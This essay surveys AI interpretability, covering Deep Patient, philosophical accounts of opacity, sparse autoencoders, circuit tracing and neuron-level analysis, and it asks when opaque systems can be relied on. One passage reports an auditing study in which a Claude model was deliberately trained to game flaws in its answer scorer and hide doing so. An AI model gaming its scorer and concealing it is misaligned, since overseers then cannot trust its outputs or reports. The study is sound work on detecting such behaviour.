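# Interpretability requirements for AI systems whose behaviour their designers cannot explain

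## Systems that work without their makers knowing how

Deep Patient is a program that predicts disease from hospital records. A research group at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built it in 2015 from the records of about 700,000 patients, and no expert specified which signs of illness it should look for. *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (Knight, 2017), an article in MIT Technology Review, uses it as an example of how the people who build modern AI systems often cannot explain why those systems produce the outputs they do. "We can build these models," Joel Dudley, who led the group, told Knight, "but we don't know how they work." Dudley thought the program's predictions were far better than those of existing methods, and was puzzled that they extended to schizophrenia, which is notoriously hard for physicians to predict.

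The published results are good, but less startling than the article makes them sound. *Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested the program on 76,214 patients whose records had not been used in training. Using data up to the end of 2013, the program estimated which of 78 diseases each patient would develop in 2014. The main measure was the chance that a patient who developed a disease had received a higher score for it than a patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Deep Patient averaged 0.773, compared with 0.659 for the same prediction method applied to the raw records. For schizophrenia the figures were 0.853 and 0.791, so much of the signal that puzzled Dudley was available without the new technique. Despite these scores, among patients who received a new diagnosis within 30 days, the disease the program ranked highest was a correct one only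 about 39% of the time.

The program did badly on high blood pressure, scoring below 0.6, and the researchers had an explanation. They had given it the number of laboratory tests each patient underwent but not the results, and since nearly everyone has the routine tests for blood pressure and mild diabetes, the counts carried little information. They could work this out because they had chosen the inputs. They had no comparable explanation for the program's successes. The features it extracted from the records were, they wrote, "not easily interpretable", and they proposed adding a separate tool to help clinicians see what drove each prediction.

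### Written programs and trained ones

The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), a background essay on that year's physics prize, compares ordinary software to a recipe because a programmer writes the steps and the computer carries them out. Suppose a programmer writes a line that flags a hospital patient as having type 2 diabetes if their haemoglobin A1C, a measure of blood sugar, is above 7.0. If the program flags the wrong person, someone can find that line, see that the threshold was responsible, ask who chose it and change it. Large programs run to millions of lines and can confuse even the people who wrote them, but everything they do still traces back to something a person wrote, usually for a reason.

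Deep Patient's makers wrote code to train the program, and the training produced the part that makes the predictions. The program contains no line of code about schizophrenia.

Training produces a *model*, a fixed computation whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. In Deep Patient, as in most current systems, the model is a neural network, made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. Deep Patient has three layers of 500 units each. For each patient, it takes in a list of 41,072 entries covering diagnoses, drugs, procedures, tests and topics in the doctors' notes. A network of this size has roughly 21 million weights.

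At the outset the weights are arbitrary and the outputs worthless. Training then repeats one short cycle:

1. Take a small batch of patient records and set some entries, chosen at random, to zero, as if a doctor had forgotten to note a drug or a diagnosis.
2. Run the damaged records through the units, which condense each one to 500 numbers, and then expand those numbers back into a full record.
3. Compare the reconstruction with the undamaged original. A formula turns the mismatch into a single number, the error.
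4. Calculate, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and shift that weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The cycle then repeats with the next batch. Step 4 replaces each weight *w* with *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as *w* changes, and *η* is a small number that scales the adjustment.

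A network can learn about medicine by filling in blanks in patient records. It can restore a missing insulin prescription only if its weights somehow reflect that insulin goes with diabetes, and 700,000 records contain many such regularities. Miotto and colleagues trained the three layers one after another, each on the output of the one below. They then dropped the reconstruction step and kept the 500 numbers from the top layer as a summary of the patient. For each disease, a second, separately trained program turned that summary into a probability.

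Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained through the same kind of cycle, but the task is to predict the next word of a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the error is large when the true word received a low probability. Later stages often use rewards instead of examples. The model produces a whole answer or carries out a task, a person or another program scores the result, and the adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both methods make small changes to the weights, repeated an enormous number of times.

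### What the makers know and what they lack

The makers of such a model chose its data, the layout of its network and its error formula, and they can look up the final value of every weight. Given enough time, they could calculate any of its outputs by hand. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a 2023 post quoted in Slashdot's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* that its researchers understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why it resulted in the behaviour they saw.

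The training cycle doesn't produce a description of the system at a level people can use, such as one that would let a doctor finish the sentence "it flagged this patient because". Step 4 keeps any change that lowers the error, whether or not the change corresponds to a medical concept or anything else a person would recognise. The error formula specifies the goal but not the method, so the makers have to discover the method afterwards, if they can.

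Knight describes how Google researchers in 2015 ran an image-recognition network in reverse, so that it generated pictures of the things it had learned to detect. Its pictures of dumbbells included a human arm, presumably because the training photographs had often shown someone holding the weight. No programmer had written a rule about arms, and a test on similar photographs might never have revealed the association, since a network that relies on an arm as well as a dumbbell will do well wherever the two appear together.

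Size makes the search much harder. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network, an ancestor of today's systems, had 30 units and fewer than 500 adjustable values, according to the Nobel Prize essay. A large language model can have more than a trillion such values. Tommi Jaakkola, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Knight that a person might understand a very small network, but not one with thousands of units in each of perhaps hundreds of layers.

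In a few small cases, researchers have worked out the procedure that a network learned. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with the great majority of their weights held at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections to trace. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers isolated a handful of components that detect the opening mark, register its type and copy that type to the end. The model could still do the task when they removed everything else, but failed when they deleted those few connections. This is about as complete as knowledge of a learned procedure gets, but the task was very simple. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of their computation remained unexplained.

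The makers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, still say they do not fully understand them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, admitted this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). By September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, every leading laboratory had a team whose job was to find out what its own AI was doing.

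### Black boxes, interpretability and explanation

Such a system is usually called a *black box*, or *opaque system*, meaning that a person can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow its reasons for an output. A system may be opaque to one person and clear to another, but Deep Patient was opaque both to the doctors who might have used it and to the people who built it. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that computer scientists struggle to explain both why a system gives a particular output and why some models perform so well on data the models have never processed before.

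*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. The word also means research that tries to increase that understanding, such as the work on quotation marks.

Here, an *explanation* is an account of why a system produced a particular output. Knight writes that explanations from Deep Patient would ideally reassure doctors that a prediction was accurate and justify, for example, a change in a patient's drugs. One account may not be able to do both. A correct description of how 21 million weights led to a high score for schizophrenia might give a psychiatrist no reason to change a prescription. The psychiatrist would need a *justification*, meaning reasons why the decision is right, and those may have little to do with what went on inside the program.

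### Dennett's question about standards

Knight took the puzzle to Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts University, who was not much troubled by it. In his newly published book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett had suggested that intelligence naturally evolves to create systems that can do things their creators do not know how to do. He was concerned with how to live with such systems wisely, and asked "what standards do we demand of them, and of ourselves?" Dennett said that if people are going to rely on these machines, they should understand as well as they can how and why the machines give their answers. Since a perfect account may not exist, people should be as cautious of a machine's explanations as they are of one another's, however clever the machine seems. He added that we should not trust a machine that cannot explain what it is doing better than we can explain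 what we do.

The last two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile. The first is to treat machine and human explanations with equal caution, but the closing remark sets a higher standard for machines. By that standard, a physician who explains a hunch no better than other physicians do may still keep a patient's trust, while a machine that explains itself no better than physicians do loses it. Knight reports no argument for this difference.

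Dennett's earlier writing makes the higher bar even more puzzling. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) held that if IBM's Watson system turned out to be better than human experts at diagnosis, doctors would have a moral duty to use its results, whether or not it could explain them. He worried instead that people credit machines with more understanding than they have, and so give them authority "far beyond their competence". The two positions may be compatible, since one can rely on a system only where it has proved itself. But a doctor using a Deep Patient prediction would have to know whether the system has proved itself on cases like the patient's, and it is hard to see how to tell without some idea of what the prediction is based on.

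Dennett's closing remark, if read as a rule, is a strict *interpretability requirement*. Such a requirement is a moral, legal or technical rule that allows a system to be used only if its workings or decisions can be explained to a stated standard. A doctor who refuses on principle to prescribe based on an unexplained score is following a moral requirement. A law that obliges lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan imposes a legal one, and an engineering team that will not release a model until it has traced certain behaviours to their source has adopted a technical one. Whether a system meets a requirement depends on what people must be able to explain, to whom and how well. Deep Patient's makers published a description of its data and training method, so it would meet a rule that required only that, but not one that required the reason behind each prediction.

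Systems of this kind raise three questions. The first is whether people can trust them, and on what evidence. A good record clearly counts as evidence. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that the record of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, justifies believing its next prediction, or at least believing that it is an excellent approximation. The second is Dennett's question about standards, which has ethical, legal and technical parts and may have different answers for proteins and for patients. The third is whether explanations that machines produce deserve the trust that people give to human explanations. This question has become more pressing since 2017, because present-day language models will supply fluent reasons for almost anything they do, unlike Deep Patient, which offered none for its predictions.

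## What it means that a system cannot be explained

When a bank refuses someone a credit card and says only that "the system has decided", the bank may know the reason and prefer not to share it. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this shallow opacity, because the bank could end it by choice. The makers of Deep Patient, by contrast, did not know how their system recognised schizophrenia. Both systems are black boxes to the people they judge, but a law that forced disclosure would help only the bank's customer.

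The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew the best-known division of this kind in 2016, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*. Burrell traced opacity to three sources:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a government conceals how its system works, to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it.
- **Lack of expertise.** The workings are open to inspection, but most people cannot read code.
- **Complexity.** A trained model combines so many quantities at once that its computation does not match the way people reason, and specialists cannot follow it either.

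One system can be opaque in all three ways, so removing one obstacle may only expose the next. If a bank hands over its model's weights, the model is no longer secret, but the customer has a file of numbers that a specialist can run but not explain. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical study of simulations in astronomy, also separates opacity caused by restricted access from opacity in the model itself. It adds that opacity can be "perspectival", meaning that only some users face it.

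### Humphreys's two definitions

Most philosophers start from a definition that comes from work on computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at time t if X does not know at that time "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the kind of being X is.

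The weaker condition is easy to meet, because it requires only one relevant element that X does not know, and X may learn it later. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity therefore comes in degrees, although the definitions look like yes-or-no tests. Two people can know different amounts about the same process, and one person can learn more about it over time. Opacity also depends on what counts as relevant, which Humphreys left open. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, suggests that an element is relevant to a person who can cite it to explain another element or the output.

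Humphreys thought that most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and too complex for anyone to follow. The obstacle is practical, since a person could in principle work through the 21 million multiplications Deep Patient performs for one patient. At one per second, without sleep, this would take about eight months. At that rate, a single word from a language model that used a trillion weights for every word would take more than 30,000 years.

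Checking a system's calculations would only confirm the arithmetic. Trained models also pose a problem that the simulations Humphreys had in mind do not. A physicist who writes a weather simulation knows which number stands for air pressure, however many steps the computer then takes. Humphreys later called the additional problem with neural networks "representational opacity". According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the quantities that a network constructs from its input may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field, so nobody can tell how the network represents the thing it makes predictions about.

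### Which part is unknown

Kathleen Creel's 2020 paper *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* divides what a person would have to know about a program into the algorithm, its realisation in code and the particular run. In a program that flags a patient as diabetic if their haemoglobin A1C is above 7.0, that rule is the algorithm, and the line a programmer typed is its realisation in code. If a laboratory sends its results in the other common unit, in which a healthy person scores about 38, the program will flag that person even though the rule and the code are both sound, and only someone who examines that run will find out why.

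*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) finds that a neural network's algorithm and its realisation are both inaccessible. Nobody can state the high-level rules by which the network turns inputs into outputs, so nobody can say how the weights carry out those rules. The run is more accessible, at least as raw data, because developers can record every number the network computes.

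Florian Boge, in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022), distinguishes not knowing how a model works from not knowing what it has learned. He thinks deep learning is opaque in both ways. The workings of a climate simulation can also be opaque, but its makers know what it contains because they put the physics in. The makers of Google's image network did not know that it linked dumbbells with arms until they had it generate images.

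Whether training is also opaque depends on what one wants to know about it. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds the finished network opaque, but not the procedure that trains it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) counts the learning process as opaque too, because it remains puzzling even with full access to the mechanism. The two views are compatible, since one can know the rule for each adjustment to the network without knowing why training produced this network and not another.

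Retraining brings a further difficulty. Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant in March and refuses the same applicant, with the same details, in June, after the bank retrained it in May. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which expert users cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. A good explanation of the June refusal might not help, because it need not include what changed. Sometimes nobody kept the records that would explain the difference, or users cannot access or use them. A clinician, for example, may have access to the update notes but no time to read them during acute care. Retraining also means that a loan officer who has spent a year learning where the model tends to go wrong has learned about a version the bank no longer uses.

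### One loan model, four people

Zednik applies Humphreys's definition to a model that estimates the risk of a loan from details such as the applicant's income, date of birth and home address. The developer, the bank, the applicant and the regulator need to know different things about the model.

The developer wants to know how the model gets from input to output, in order to correct it. Access to the weights is not enough, because the output may depend on a pattern spread over many of them. At a bank that uses the model to assess applicants, a teller has to know the format in which to enter a date of birth, and a back-office employee has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk, but neither needs to know about the weights. The applicant wants to know which facts led to the refusal, such as a low income. The regulator wants to know whether the model has learned to associate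 a foreign place of birth with risk.

An explanation of a loan model that helps one person may be useless to another. If the developer traces a high score to a group of units in the third layer, that doesn't help the applicant. If the bank varies the inputs and finds that a slightly higher income would have reversed the decision, the applicant learns something useful, but the developer still can't repair the model. Zednik observes that several of the people who need explanations have to look "out", at the facts about the world that the model's variables stand for, rather than inside the model. Calling the loan model opaque is therefore incomplete without saying to whom it is opaque, and about what.

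Letting each person's role set the standard for an explanation is risky. The back-office employee needs to know only that 0.794 means "high" to do the job, and could go on refusing foreign-born applicants for years without noticing.

### What can be read inside a language model

Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* states without qualification that "nobody understands how large language models work". Developers and researchers who can inspect a model's internals have the best chance of explaining it, so the claim is best tested by how much they can find out.

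A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, called its *activation vector*. Every layer of the network reads this list and adds to the values in it. Some parts of a layer carry information from one token to another, and other parts consist of neurons, the simple units described earlier. Researchers can record all these numbers, but they have no labels to show what they represent.

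The simplest tool for reading a model's activations is a *linear probe*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a text is in French. The researcher runs the model on thousands of texts, some of them French, and records the activation vector *h* at one layer. A standard statistical procedure then finds a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w* · *h* + *b* tends to be positive for French texts and negative for the rest. If this formula also sorts new texts correctly, the vector contains information about whether a text is in French.

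A probe may find information that the model does not use. Even a network with random weights passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe can sometimes unscramble it. Researchers therefore often add the probe's weight vector *w* to the model's activations and check whether the output changes. Probes also detect only the properties that researchers thought to test for.

*Sparse autoencoders* are also meant to find which questions to ask about a network. Researchers turned to them because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The blog essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*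 illustrates this with two neurons that together represent five concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a *feature*, and each *f* is a number, zero or above, that measures how strongly the feature is present. Training reduces the gap between the two sides while penalising the total of the *f*s, so that most are zero for any token. The dictionary can hold millions of features. To name a feature, researchers read the texts on which its *f* is highest and look for what those texts share.

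In 2024 Anthropic found features for millions of concepts in its Claude Sonnet model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearby features related to San Francisco and California, according to a summary in the forum thread *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*. When researchers held the bridge feature at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affected the model's output and was not merely correlated with the topic.

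### From features to steps

*Circuit tracing* tries to explain how a model reaches its answer to a single prompt, which a list of features does not do. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In their clearest example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin, or worked out the state first.

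The researchers proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, built from features that people could label, and added correction terms for whatever the substitute got wrong.
2. They ran the prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the final word.
3. They discarded the weak contributions and grouped similar features, which left a diagram small enough to read.
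4. They went back to the original model and interfered with the features in the diagram, to see whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that favour the names of capital cities. Together, the Texas and capital-city features raised the probability of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step influenced the answer. A weaker route also led directly from Dallas to Austin, so both of the original guesses were partly right.

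This is a fairly convincing explanation of one run, in Creel's sense. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The diagrams leave out what determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, since the method takes that part of the computation as given.

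### Putting activations into words

Features and diagrams both need someone to interpret them. An *activation verbalizer* is a language model that takes an activation vector and describes it in English. Nobody has correct descriptions to train it on, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) pairs the verbalizer with a second model, which has to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The pair is called a *natural language autoencoder*, and the ones in the study recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the vectors.

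In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line is about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and changed related words to match. They then converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

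The verbalizer is also a large trained network, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it "fundamentally a black box". They cannot tell which part of a vector led to a given phrase, and the verbalizer may add inferences that the vector does not contain. Its descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

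A high reconstruction score is poor evidence that a description is true, so the rebuilding step cannot be relied on to prevent such errors. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A verbalizer is first trained on summaries written by Claude, and the paper used sensible summaries for one verbalizer and deliberate falsehoods for another. After the main training, 99.3% of the second verbalizer's statements were implausible, yet the model that rebuilt vectors from them recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% when the summaries were sensible. Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 is much better than either, with 64% of its statements about themes judged plausible, but only 24% of those about details. The rabbit is more credible because when the researchers changed it, the poem changed too.

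### Maps that disagree

Sparse autoencoders had already disappointed many of the people who worked on them. In 2024 OpenAI used one to extract 16 million features from GPT-4 and reported that many were hard to interpret, with no clear pattern in the texts that activated them. The features also left out a good deal of information. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions built from the features, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

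A more basic problem is that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and the same data can learn different features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one large case, only 30% of the features were shared. If the features were simply the model's own concepts, the autoencoders should have agreed much more.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to an episode in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for false positives. Similarly, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random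 weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. The Dallas result meets this standard fairly well, since an untrained network would not have answered "Sacramento".

Accurate features can also fail to show why a model behaves as it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores a model's answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it did so. Investigators with a sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive behind it, and the tool did not reliably improve their results. Investigators with a natural language autoencoder identified the motive more often, sometimes without access to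 the training data. That tool was more useful even though it is opaque and anyone can check the arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder.

### The return to single neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a similar project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

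Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and thinks that many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call that an arbitrary mixture. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity is included. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

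Other work supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown in January that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do, and had traced circuits directly through them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

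A description of a neuron should predict what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that an explanation could ignore most of the activity, although they accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

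The remaining 7.8% is still a lot to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron were clear on its own, someone who spent one second on each would need more than three days for a single token in the largest case, and would then have to work out how the neurons fit together.

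*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether these techniques work on the laboratories' own models, whose designs are not public, though its author expects at least some of them to transfer. A neuron that people can describe is also not always the best tool for a practical task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen to detect harmful text did so better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

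Researchers can say what many neurons and features in large language models do, and for some prompts they can identify the main steps and change the answer by altering one of them. The claim that "nobody understands how large language models work" is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can explain anything inside them. But researchers cannot account for the whole computation of any frontier model, and they can almost never do so even for a single answer. The nearest thing to a complete account is the quotation-mark procedure described earlier, which came from a small model designed to be easy to trace.

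With partial knowledge of this sort, it is easier to prove that something is present than that it is absent. Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model, and the regulator asks again about place of birth. An examiner can show that birthplace influenced a refusal by finding one route from it to the answer and showing that blocking that route changes the result. To show from the model's internals that birthplace had no influence, the examiner would have to rule out every route, including those through the applicant's name or writing style, and too little of the computation is understood for anyone to do that.

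## Trusting a system on its record

The regulator could also test the loan model's behaviour without understanding how it works internally. An examiner can submit ten thousand pairs of applications that differ only in place of birth and count how often the two decisions differ. Several philosophers think such evidence can justify using an opaque system, and that people who also demand an explanation are asking for something they willingly do without in other areas.

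### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform. A driver relies on the brakes, and a doctor who orders a scan because of a Deep Patient score relies on the score. Philosophers usually keep the word *trust* for a richer attitude. In Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), trust depends on another person's goodwill, so it can be betrayed. Her example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who reportedly used his punctual habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them.

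Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, makes a similar distinction using work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's words for trust fall into two groups. "Reliable" and "capable" express performance trust, while "sincere" and "ethical" express moral trust. One targeting system may find and hit enemy vehicles every time but ignore nearby civilians. Another may strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians are close. Wood thinks it is a mistake to rank the two systems on a single scale of trustworthiness.

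Trusting a system on its record means relying on its performance, without assuming that it has goodwill. A doctor who acts on a disease score, for example, only needs the score to be right often enough. But a record covers only what somebody decided to count. If an army counts hits on targets and ignores bystanders, a weapon that hits every target will have a perfect record even if it cannot distinguish targets from bystanders.

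### The case for relying on an opaque system

The argument runs as follows:

1. What warrants relying on a system's output is its reliability, meaning how often it is right under stated conditions.
2. People can measure reliability without knowing how the system works.
3. The conditions in which people will use the system resemble those in which they tested it.
4. So an opaque system can warrant reliance.

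Alex London defends trusting a system on its record with examples from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still unclear. London adds that a convincing theory can be worse than none. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular beats after an attack predict sudden death. A randomised trial reported by Echt and colleagues in 1991 found that 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

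The comparison with drugs supports premise 2 better than premise 3. Human biology varies little from one hospital to another, so a drug that works in Boston will probably work in Leeds. A trained model may depend on local habits, such as which tests doctors tend to order, and these can differ even between hospitals in the same town.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek base the argument on *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. *Grounds for Trust* (2018) extends this view to computer simulations, as *computational reliabilism*, and names four kinds of evidence that a computation is reliable: verification and validation, tests of whether the results hold when the assumptions change, the method's history of successes and failures, and expert judgment. The list suits a weather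 simulation better than a neural network, because verification means checking that a program correctly carries out the steps its designers intended, and nobody intended any particular steps for recognising schizophrenia. The evidence that a trained model is reliable therefore comes mostly from comparing its outputs with known answers.

Sometimes there are no known answers to check a system against. Astronomers who turn sparse radio data into a picture of a black hole cannot compare it with the black hole itself, and very different pictures fit the same data. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that scientists can still establish that an opaque method is reliable, but only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. The paper's main concern about machine learning in this field is that some of the models would learn from simulations of hot plasma, which are themselves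 opaque and possibly biased. A model that reproduced the simulations perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes, and testing it against more of the same simulations would not reveal them.

In *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Eamon Duede asks what kind of evidence a network's record provides. Scientists trust a thermometer partly because they know the physics behind it, and an expert partly because the expert has had recognised training and can answer questions. Duede argues that neither reason applies to deep learning. That leaves induction: the model has been right in the cases people have checked, the next case is like them, so the model will probably be right again. This argument is only as good as the claim that the next case is like the others, and knowing the mechanism is one of the usual ways to support that claim.

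### When the doctor and the machine disagree

Some philosophers go further and say that a person should defer to a more reliable system rather than just take its output into account. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls this view *AI preemptionism*. On this view, the system's output replaces the user's own reasons, because adding a less reliable person's judgment lowers overall accuracy.

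Whether a doctor should defer to a more accurate system depends on whether the doctor has any way of spotting the system's mistakes. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a system does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the system will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who always defers will be right 90% of the time, and one who settles disagreements by tossing a coin will be right 85% of the time. A doctor who could tell which disagreements were the system's mistakes would be right 98% of the time.

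Lange rejects preemptionism, partly because opacity makes mistakes hard to spot. A human expert who is out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, but a system that returns only a verdict gives no such sign. Users may also assume that so successful a system has already taken their own reasons into account. And a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict is left with no reasoning at all. Lange's alternative is to defer by default but to hold back in any of four situations:

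- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees
- the user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not consider

The last of these is the hardest to apply to an opaque system. To know that Deep Patient has overlooked something, a doctor must have some idea of what it took into account. Checking the list of inputs is sometimes enough, since a program that receives no laboratory results cannot have used them. But the list does not help when the system has the relevant fact and has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

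### The pneumonia model

A model of pneumonia risk did that. In the mid-1990s an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which Rich Caruana worked on. A neural network did best, scoring 0.86 on the scale used for Deep Patient, while logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 0.77.

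Other researchers on the project had used the same data to train a system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Every doctor involved knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

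The neural network had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern, though nobody could tell from its weights. The team decided that the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, which had scored lower. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried that it might contain similar errors that no readable rule had exposed. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, and the researchers suspected that this was again because such patients get care sooner or get more of it.

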